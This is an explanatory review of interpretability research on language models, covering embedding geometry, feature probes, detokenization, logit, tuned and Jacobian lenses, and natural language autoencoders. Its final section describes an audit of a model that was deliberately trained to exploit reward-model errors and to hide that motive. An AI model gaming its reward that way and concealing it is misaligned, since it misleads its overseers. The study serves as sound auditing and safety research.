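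Oversized coordinates can dominate the cosine between two rows. The rows (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but without the first coordinate it is 0. For this reason Papadimitriou and Prince compared the rank order of the coordinates in two rows, which limits the effect of a single huge value. When they repeated their comparison with human similarity ratings using cosine and ordinary distance, they got nearly the same results, so the distortion had little effect there. A quick test for any other table is to drop the few largest coordinates and see whether the neighbour lists change. Oversized coordinates need not represent anything, so a coordinate's size is not evidence that it has a meaning.

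### Predicting word properties from rows

Researchers can also train a probe to find directions that predict known facts about words, instead of choosing a direction by hand. The facts often come from feature norms, which psychologists compile by asking people about words. For the McRae norms, up to 30 people listed properties for each of 541 nouns, such as "bird" for "raven", and their answers included 2,526 different properties. The Buchanan norms are similar and cover 4,436 words. The Binder norms contain ratings of 534 words from 0 to 6 on 62 scales, such as taste and brightness.

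Many studies have treated successful prediction of a property from embeddings as evidence that the embeddings encode it. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on BERT. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results again, with the same code and data, so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

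For the McRae norms, their probe compresses a word's 768 numbers into 25, then predicts a score for every property from those. Earlier studies had often allowed 50 to 300 intermediate numbers, which let the probe memorize its training words. The researchers trained the probe on nine tenths of the words, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every word had been tested. For each test word, they compared the ten highest-scoring properties with those that people had listed. They measured the match with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the ten that people had listed with the share of people's list that the ten covered. For Binder, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

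As controls, they also predicted the norms from the norms themselves to find the highest score the method can reach, then shuffled the properties among words at random, preserving only the data's sparsity and range of values. In a last version, they used random numbers.

| Norms | Real | Ceiling | Shuffled | Shuffled ceiling | Random numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McRae (F1) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
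| Buchanan (F1) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder (correlation) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The score of 0.25 is close to the ceiling of 0.27. The ceiling is low largely because the probe has very few examples to learn from. The McRae norms contain 7,259 noun-property pairs, and the average property belongs to only about three nouns.

In Abdelhalim and colleagues' results, the shuffled features scored well below the real ones, at 40% of the real score for McRae, 33% for Buchanan and 41% for Binder. The paper nevertheless says the shuffled features reached "nearly the same scores" as the real ones. The shuffled score for McRae is fairly close to the shuffled ceiling, but that is a separate comparison. The gap between the real and shuffled scores is decent evidence that BERT's embeddings contain information about these properties.

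Still, meaningless features should not score 0.10 or 0.30 if the score measures knowledge about individual words. They possibly do because some properties are more common than others and some scales have higher ratings, so a probe can raise its score by giving much the same answer for every word. This might also explain why correlations were still high in another control, which replaced the Binder ratings with differences in character length. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without a shuffled score for comparison.

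Abdelhalim and colleagues also checked whether the predicted properties place a word near the right words. For McRae, the probe recovered 37% of a word's ten nearest neighbours, against 19% with shuffled features. The 19% is probably just chance, though they call it competitive. If the neighbours come from the 54 or so words in one test group, picking ten of the other 53 at random would give 19%. The same calculation gives 2% for Buchanan and 19% for Binder, which also match the shuffled results. So the real features reproduce a good part of the similarity between words, and the shuffled ones apparently reproduce none.

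Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that such probes measure similarity between words rather than individual properties. A probe could predict that a raven has feathers because "raven" lies near other birds, even if no direction in the table represents feathers. Their best evidence is a control in which they replaced the correct categories, such as "bird" for "raven", with random ones and left all other properties unchanged. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, so the overall score cannot support the claim that the embeddings encode categories.

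This control doesn't show that the embeddings lack categories, though. People listed an average of 13.4 properties per noun, including some that weren't categories. The control left the other properties correct, which limited how far the score could fall. To support a claim about categories, a study has to score the categories alone and compare the result with the score for shuffled categories. Even then, it would show only that the categories can be read from the embeddings.

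These scores also come from BERT, a 2018 model. A current model might not give the same scores, because the mean cosine differs so much between BERT-base-uncased and Qwen3-8B. The controls are easy to repeat on any model with public weights.

### Training a table with readable coordinates

Most of the freedom to rotate the table disappears if it cannot contain negative numbers. For example, rotating (0, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 0), which has a negative entry. The coordinates of a non-negative table may therefore have fixed meanings.

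Gaukstad and colleagues tried this with a small BERT-style model with two blocks, 256 coordinates per word and a vocabulary of 2,000 common words. For each coordinate, they took the ten words with the highest values and asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether all ten belonged to one category. With non-negative numbers alone, none of the 256 coordinates passed. One that came close had "scotland", "australia" and "wales" among its top words, but also "moving" and "located".

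They then added a penalty to the training, which they call coherence. Write $M_{ij}$ for the value of word $i$ on coordinate $j$, and $r_i$ for the whole row of word $i$. The main part of the penalty for coordinate $j$ is

$$\sum_i v_i\, \|r_i - \bar{r}_j\|^2, \qquad v_i = \frac{M_{ij}^2}{\sum_k M_{kj}^2}$$

where $\bar{r}_j$ is the average row under the weights $v_i$. The sum is small when the words with high values on the coordinate lie close together in the table. Further terms push every word to have a coordinate that fits it and every coordinate to fit some word. Sparsity, a more common remedy, limits how many words a coordinate responds to. It doesn't limit which ones, so a sparse coordinate may still respond to a handful of unrelated words.

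Across five training runs with the penalty, an average of 88 of the 256 coordinates passed. Many of these respond to years or numbers, while another has "appointed", "promoted", "awarded" and "elected" among its top words. The model predicted hidden words correctly 52.4% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the ordinary version, and took twice as long to train.

The count of 88 is uncertain. Gaukstad and colleagues themselves advise caution about a language model's judgements, and the ten top words don't show what a coordinate's lower values do. In one run with 81 passes, 11 coordinates stood for numbers and eight for years, and several others had labels as vague as "past action verbs". Gaukstad and colleagues also measured the overlap between a coordinate's top words and a group of neighbours in the ordinary table, and this improved too. But the penalty rewards coordinates for picking out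 groups of neighbours, so that improvement is partly to be expected.

The researchers didn't train a sparse table for comparison, but they did compare the two penalties on images of a handwritten 6 at different angles. Every coordinate responded to a particular range of angles with the coherence penalty, compared with 63% with the sparsity penalty. On images of two different digits, some training runs kept the digits apart and others merged them, so the meaning of a coordinate can change from one run to the next even when each run gives readable results. The main obstacle for someone who has to explain an existing model is that the method requires training a new one, so it doesn't make the table of GPT-2 or Llama any easier to read. No one has shown that the method works at the scale of current models, either.

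### The space between tokens

The embedding table contains only one point per token, although words like "neighbour" and "direction" suggest a continuous space in which every point means something. The tokens' points are far apart. Jia and colleagues measured average nearest-neighbour cosines of 0.23 to 0.49, which correspond to angles of about 77 to 60 degrees.

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) raises a more formal objection. The manifold hypothesis holds that token embeddings lie on a smooth surface, so the area around any point looks like flat space with a fixed number of dimensions. The paper lists tokens where a statistical test rejects this hypothesis in models including Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Some are fragments such as "uddled", but others are ordinary words such as "Georgia" and "Environmental".

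Such exceptions undermine general claims about the shape of the table, such as a single figure for its dimension. Neighbour lists and projections of existing tokens are safer because they compare actual rows and don't assume a surface between them. It is riskier to interpret a point that belongs to no token, such as the midpoint between "Georgia" and "Florida" or a row shifted towards "big". A two-dimensional plot makes such points look more natural than they are and adds its own distortions.

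Averaged rows are points of this kind, and they are common in this research. When a word had several tokens, Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged the tokens' vectors to represent the word. In GPT-2, the same procedure would represent "empowers" by the midpoint between the rows for " em" and "powers". GPT-2 never looks up that midpoint, because it receives the two rows at separate positions.

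## Following word fragments into words in the first blocks

GPT-2's embedding table has no row for "empowers", so the model has to build a vector for the word from the fragments " em" and "powers" as it processes the text. It can do this only at "powers" or later, because " em" receives no information from the tokens after it. Researchers call this detokenization. If it works, later blocks can use the vector at the last fragment much as if the word had been a single token.

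### Evidence for an internal vocabulary

One way to check whether a vector stands for a whole word is to have the model write out the word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran Llama2-7B, which has 32 blocks, on Wikipedia text and took the vector at the last fragment of each split word. They then gave the model a second prompt asking it to repeat a word twice, with the vector in place of that word's embedding. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. It produced some words only with vectors from other layers, and 22.6% with none. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's internal vocabulary may lack those words, but the prompt may also have failed to elicit them.

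They also made nonwords by shuffling the fragments of 10,000 real words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the last fragment's vector at layer 13, but only 61% using the fragment before it. The vectors of words and nonwords therefore differ mainly once the word is complete.

Detokenization also seems to hide the fragments themselves. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to name the current token and its neighbours from the vector at one position. At the last token of a split word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers. It didn't fall this way at other tokens. They turned this "erasure" into a score for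 any run of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that the probe at position $t$ assigns to the correct token at position $t+i$. The sign $s(t,i)$ is +1 if that token belongs to the run and −1 otherwise. A run scores high when its own tokens become hard for the probes to read and the tokens before it don't.

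On 500 Wikipedia articles, the method extracted about 1,800 sequences from Llama-2-7b, and 44.9% of them were split words or names. But it found less than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the extracted sequences were split words or names, and others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". Erasure does occur on average, but a low score is weak evidence of whether the model has recognized a particular word.

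### How Llama 2 combines two fragments

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced detokenization to individual components. A word that the tokenizer always splits has no single-token vector to serve as a reference. They therefore took English words that are single tokens in Llama2-7B's vocabulary and split them artificially. Their measure of success, canonicity, compares the last fragment's vector with the one that the model computes for the intact word:

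$$c = \cos\big(x^{30}_{\text{last fragment}},\ x^{30}_{\text{intact word}}\big)$$

Layer numbers start at zero, so Layer 30 is the second-to-last block and Layer 1 is the second. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, against 24% in the lowest fifth. The split "ad" + "vanced" works well, but after "advance" + "d" the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Such continuations are a sign that detokenization has failed.

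To separate the work of attention from that of the feed-forward layer, the researchers paired successful splits with failed ones:

- "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48) have the same last fragment. Any difference at the last position must have come from the first fragment through attention.
- "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51) have the same first fragment, so the difference starts with the last one.

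They built more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. For each pair, they copied one component's output at the last position from the successful run into the failed run. They then measured how far this moved the failed run towards the successful word:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

In pairs with different first fragments, copying the Layer 1 attention output raised the cosine with the intact form of the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful runs. This closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. In pairs with the same first fragment, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the Layer 1 feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the first fragment, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the embedding of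 the last fragment.

Two controls support this account. Copying the attention output also raised agreement with the intact word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, while copying it from an unrelated word gave 3.9%. On a measure that suits both split words and ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same kind of patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary pairs. Copying the attention output reproduces only part of the effect, though, since successful splits agreed with the intact word 60.4% of the time.

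Three attention heads account for most of the attention effect and together close 39% of the gap. Their effect comes from the content they copy from the first fragment. Exchanging their attention weights between the two runs changes almost nothing, so you could not tell from an attention map why one split works and the other fails. The vectors these heads add align only weakly with the intact word's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads.

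The early feed-forward layers therefore still contribute a lot. Deleting the Layer 1 feed-forward output at the last position lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and deleting the Layer 0 output has a similar effect. After Layer 3, deleting any single feed-forward output changes very little.

Kaplan and colleagues had already found signs of this in the same model. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then deleted only the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word's embedding. The share of words they could read from the last fragment fell from 85% to 18%, while random deletions had little effect. This test is partly circular, because they used the same lens to choose the outputs and to measure the effect of deleting them. Their second test avoids this problem. When they split country names and asked for the capitals, the model answered 88% correctly. Deleting the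 word-like outputs reduced this to 41%, while deleting the same number of random ones reduced it to 74%.

### Longer words and other models

Words with more fragments need more layers, but not in proportion. In Llama2-7B, the vector at the last position closes 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for words with two fragments, Layer 5 for three and Layer 6 for six. The positions in between pass information along. In "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", for example, information about "ant" can reach "tion" through "ic" and "ipa". Busigin and Pinter tested this by replacing the vectors at the middle positions of a successful run with those from a failed run. Canonicity fell by up to 9% in words with three fragments and up to 21% in words with five. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about a layer later than the position before it.

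The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models they tested, within roughly the first 6% to 30% of layers. How quickly it appeared depended on how the model represents position. GPT-2 learns a vector for each absolute position in the text. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores as that distance grows. The table shows eight of the models.

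| Model | Position encoding | Layers | 80% of gap, two fragments | 80% of gap, four fragments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J-6B | RoPE | 28 | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
| Llama2-7B | RoPE | 32 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RoPE | 26 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | RoPE | 32 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | Layer 5 | Layer 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | 24 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 |
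| GPT2-XL | learned | 48 | Layer 7 | Layer 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |

All six RoPE models needed fewer layers than any of the five models with learned positions. Size, training data and tokenizer don't divide the models in the same way. GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, for example, share a tokenizer and a training corpus but need different numbers of layers. This is still a correlation across twelve models, none larger than 7.1 billion parameters. A stronger test would train two models that differ only in position encoding.

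Busigin and Pinter suggest that a RoPE head can pick out the preceding token at once, while a model with learned positions first has to work out which token that is. They haven't tested this, and an earlier analysis of GPT-2 complicates it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied GPT-2's first attention layer without running any text through it. They split the attention score between a current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ into six terms. One of these depends on the two tokens' embedding rows $e_i$ and $e_j$, apart from the scaling by normalization:

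$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the head's queries and keys, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations from normalization. The researchers ranked all 50,257 possible earlier tokens with "iens" as the current token. In head 7, " sap" came first and "Al" second, which form " sapiens" and "Aliens" when joined with "iens".

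They then compared such rankings with how often token pairs occur in web text, using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Head 7 scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The terms that depend on position favoured nearby tokens in this same first layer, so GPT-2 doesn't need several layers to acquire some preference for them. That preference may still be too imprecise to single out the preceding fragment.

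The weights show which fragments a head tends to connect, but not whether connecting them produces a word. In GPT2-Large and GPT2-XL, the vector at the last fragment closes only 2.3% of the gap at Layer 1. So in a model of this family, the vector at "powers" probably doesn't yet represent "empowers" after one or two blocks.

### Predicting whether a split will work

If the early layers assemble the word, their vectors should indicate whether they have succeeded. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average vector of failed splits from the average vector of successful ones, then scored new splits by projecting their vectors onto this direction. At Layer 2 of Llama2-7B, the AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on isolated words still scored 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94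 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

These scores come from an easier task than the one a user would face. The researchers kept only the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, leaving out the unclear cases in between. They also put artificial splits into natural sentences. The method could eventually warn of a bad split before the model answers, if it also works on rare names and technical terms that the tokenizer actually splits.

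### Turning assembled words into new tokens

A vector that represents a whole word can also be added to the embedding table as a new row. Kaplan and colleagues took the earliest vector from which Llama2-7B could repeat a word, mapped it into the input and output tables, and trained a small correction while the rest of the model stayed fixed. This reduced the number of input tokens by 10.5% to 14.5%, depending on the text. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model predicted 53.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 53.5% before the change. When they started from the average of the fragments' rows instead, accuracy was 21.1%.

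Averaging sometimes works better, however. Mehta and colleagues tried both averaged and assembled vectors as starting points in fourteen languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and then trained the embeddings further. Assembled vectors gave better results for most languages in non-Latin scripts, but averages worked best for languages in the Latin alphabet.

They also found cases where the model merged tokens into a fragment before completing the word. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could repeat "Lay" from the first-layer vector at "ay", and "Layla" from the fifth-layer vector at "la". This pattern appeared in several languages, including Gujarati. The test counts any output that begins with the right letters, so it would accept "Layer" for "Lay". Some successes may therefore not be separate entries in an internal vocabulary.

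Mehta and colleagues added such intermediate pieces to the vocabulary as well, in a method called FragMend. From only 1,000 text sequences, it found two to three times as many new entries as adding whole words alone. One piece can have several vectors, since "the" inside "they" has a different vector from "the" inside "either". In three of the four languages tested, choosing the vector from the earliest successful layer gave better reading comprehension than averaging the candidates. In the fourth, Amharic, the two choices performed almost the same. These improvements show that the assembled vectors are useful as input, but they don't show that the model normally builds words from the same pieces.

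### How long a position still stands for its token

Anyone who labels a position "powers" in a late block assumes that the vector there still represents that token. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers* and found that most tokens remain identifiable. Abdelhalim and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but used a different measure.

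| Test | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned linear map, then nearest token in the same text (Brunner and colleagues) | BERT-Base | Correct for 93% of tokens at the last layer |
| The same lookup without the map (Brunner and colleagues) | BERT-Base | Reliable up to layer 4, then a steady decline |
| Cosine with the original embedding (Abdelhalim and colleagues) | Not named for this test | "Dropped substantially" by mid-depth, with no figure |
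| Linear probe that names the token (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b | Early fall at the last token of words and names |

The first and third results can both be true. If a block rotated every vector by 90 degrees, each token's cosine with its original embedding would be zero, but a linear map could reverse the rotation and recover every token. A low cosine therefore shows that the vector has changed, but the information may still be there. The second test is closer to what Abdelhalim and colleagues measured, and its score also declines with depth.

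The 93% figure comes from a lookup that chose among the tokens of one text, 58 on average, while Feucht and colleagues' probes chose from a vocabulary of 32,000 or 128,000. The embeddings that Brunner and colleagues tried to recover also included position vectors, which may have helped, although they cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. BERT's training also favors preserving the token, because BERT predicts the word at each position, whereas Llama predicts the next one.

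Even when a token can be recovered from its vector, it may be only a small part of what the vector contains. Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to each input embedding affect the vector at a given position. The position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of this influence after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last. It was still the largest single influence for about 70% of tokens in the last two layers.

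For split words, "erasure" is probably too strong. In the same early layers of Llama2-7B where the probes stop detecting the fragments, Kaplan and colleagues could often get the model to reproduce the whole word, including those fragments, so the information seems to have changed form. A label at the last fragment should therefore name the whole word once a test like theirs can recover it, and should say that the vector also contains context.

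### From fragments to meaning, and beyond English

None of these experiments explains how the feed-forward layer arrives at the right meaning. Canonicity shows that "po" + "or" ends up close to the model's vector for "poor", but it doesn't identify the neurons responsible or explain why "err" + "or" fails. Kaplan and colleagues think that the feed-forward layers retrieve stored words. Busigin and Pinter reject a simple lookup because canonicity changed smoothly as they scaled the Layer 1 feed-forward output. This is weak evidence, because they scaled the output after the layer had computed it, and canonicity would also have changed smoothly if that output were a stored word vector.

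Feucht and colleagues give a reason to expect that language models store the meanings of split words in some form. Llama 2 splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", and nobody could work out its meaning from those two words. Tests with artificial splits may not settle whether models store these meanings, because a model rarely or never saw those splits in training but saw common natural splits many times.

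The detailed mechanism is also known only for English, where fewer words are split into several tokens. Among the test words that *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) lists for Llama-3.1-70B, 55 of 75 English words were single tokens, compared with 17 of 64 German and 20 of 64 French words. The list isn't a random sample, because its compilers deliberately chose words with different numbers of tokens.

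Mehta and colleagues recovered whole words in many languages, but they didn't trace the attention heads and feed-forward layers that build them. The assembled vectors also made poor embeddings for languages the model doesn't officially support. In scripts where one token may be only part of a character, the model would presumably have to assemble characters before words. Busigin and Pinter's longest splits had six fragments, all from English words, so they don't show how many layers that would take.

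## Reading the vectors between blocks

After GPT-2's early blocks combine " em" and "powers", later blocks keep changing the vector at "powers". To follow these changes, an explainer needs a lens, which translates a vector from the middle of the model into tokens or sentences.

### The logit lens

The simplest lens skips the remaining blocks. It multiplies the vector after block $l$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token:

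$$\text{logits}^{\,l} = W_U\, x^{l}$$

Suppose a model has two dimensions and three tokens, and the vector after some block is (2, 1). The next block adds (−1, 2), so the vector becomes (1, 3). Leaving out the final normalization, the logit lens gives these readings:

| Token's row | Score at (2, 1) | Probability | Score at (1, 3) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.09 |
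| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.26 | 3 | 0.67 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.24 |

The first token has the highest score before the block, and the second token has the highest score after it. The block raised the third token's score the most, by 3 points, but that token started so low that it still ranks second. An explainer should therefore look at the change in scores as well as the ranking to find out what a block did.

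Repeating this at every layer shows how a prediction develops. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model processes the sequence "A B C A B", and "C" enters the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and ranks first by the last layer. The probabilities before the last layer are hypothetical, because the model produces an output only after the last layer.

### Why early readings are poor, and the tuned lens

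The logit lens assumes that every block stores information in the format that the unembedding uses. This is roughly true of the last few blocks but often false of earlier ones. Suppose the later blocks of the toy model always rotate the vector by 90 degrees, so that (3, −1) becomes (1, 3). The early vector already determines that the second token will be more likely, but the logit lens multiplies (3, −1) by the token rows directly and gives the first token a probability of 0.98.

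The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$:

$$\text{logits}^{\,l} = W_U\,(A_l\, x^{l} + b_l)$$

Training adjusts both until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final output across many texts. In the toy model, $A_l$ would become the 90-degree rotation, and the lens would correctly give the second token a probability of 0.67.

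This training goal rewards the lens for matching the final output, no matter how it does so. Suppose the vector at a middle layer encodes that a question is about a spider, but the model hasn't yet computed how many legs a spider has. If "8" usually follows "spider" in the training texts, the tuned lens can learn to translate the spider vector into "8". The prediction would be correct, but the lens would have added a step that the model had not yet computed. The constant $b_l$ can also add common tokens to the prediction even when the vector contains no information about them.

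### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead in this way on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. They considered it less useful than the plain logit lens for examining such steps. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how changes in a vector affect the output. It starts from how a small change to the vector at layer $l$ and position $t$ would alter the final vector at that position and every later one. The Jacobian matrix contains these rates of change, and the researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 texts:

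$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\, t,\, t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right]$$

The reading is then $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_l\, x^l))$. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the toy model, $J_l$ is the rotation, so the lens again reads (3, −1) as (1, 3). Because the later blocks of a real model respond differently to each text, the average captures what a vector generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later, but not the vector's role in a particular text.

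The J-lens also gives every token a direction at every layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes this direction as $v_t = J_l^{\top} u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding row with the linear parts of the final normalization merged into it. In the toy model, the second token's row (0, 1) becomes the direction (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the early vector raises that token's score by 1, and no other step of the same length raises it more. In a real model, this holds for the average effect of a very small step. It may not hold for larger changes, so researchers have to test them.

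The J-lens can show intermediate results. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 and then 42 reached the top of the reading, followed by the answer, 49, in the last layers.

To test whether the model uses such intermediate results, Gurnee and colleagues swapped pairs of concepts. If a vector contains 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 unit of "ant", the swap leaves 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap, it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a random concept of the same kind produced the correct answer for the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

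Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number, and that the swaps don't work merely because the "ant" direction contains some of the "6" direction.

### Inside and outside the J-space

A few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, can rebuild part of a vector. Gurnee and colleagues call this part its J-space component. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's vectors. To find out how much this component matters, they obtained representations of concepts without the J-lens, split each into its J-space component and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part.

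| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five when naming its choice | New answer first on two-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the first task, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. The method partly guarantees success on this task, because the J-lens finds directions by their effect on what the model says. The results on two-step questions are more informative, since the model never outputs the intermediate concept. The remainder contained at least 85% of the variance in that experiment, yet most of its effect disappeared when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-space.

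The J-space still leaves out much of what a model does. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its vectors. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens showed "Spanish" in every task, although the model used that representation in only some of them.

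Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position had similar results. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment classification. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell less when the model could write out its steps. An explanation based only on the J-space would therefore miss many routine skills, including much of the model's grammar.

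Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Either those layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the lens can't read it. One experiment suggests that the vectors themselves change around where the readings become clear. The researchers replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured, without using the J-lens, which country the vector resembled more. In early layers, the resemblance followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, the vector was usually close to one country or the other.

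The basic J-lens has directions only for single tokens. Barez and colleagues point out that a reading of "photo" could therefore come from "photoperiodism" or from many other words. This limitation may explain why swaps worked poorly for number words, but it could just as well be that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space.

### Asking for an answer in words

Patchscopes avoids this restriction to a fixed list of tokens by letting a model describe the vector. The explainer inserts the vector into a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" at the position of the question mark, and the model continues the pattern. The test that Kaplan and colleagues used to recover whole words from fragments works similarly. But a normal model has never received a vector from a middle layer in this position, so it may give a distorted answer or miss important information.

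LatentQA trains a copy of the model on examples that each consist of a vector, a question and an answer. In one example, the vector comes from a prompt that tells the model to express "triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The question asks how the assistant writes its responses, and the answer mentions self-assured victory. The trained copy can then answer questions about new vectors.

But it may answer correctly without describing what the vector represents. It can roughly reconstruct the original text and infer an answer from that. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this failure to be severe and common. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained similar question-answering models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and found that simple rewording changed their scores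 by up to 10%. When asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock, one of these models invented a story about memorable brand names.

### Natural language autoencoders

The main method in the same paper needs no questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a vector in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimizes the average squared error

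$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(x)} \left\| x - \mathrm{AR}(z) \right\|^2$$

where $x$ is the vector scaled to length 1, $z$ is the description, AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the source text written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far during the later training. They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.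 It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the question. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples. These examples are strong, independent evidence for this one diagnosis.

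### The hidden-motive audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs can help an auditor find a model's hidden motive. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study. According to this study, reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide the reason.

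The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the target and use tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the target's training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

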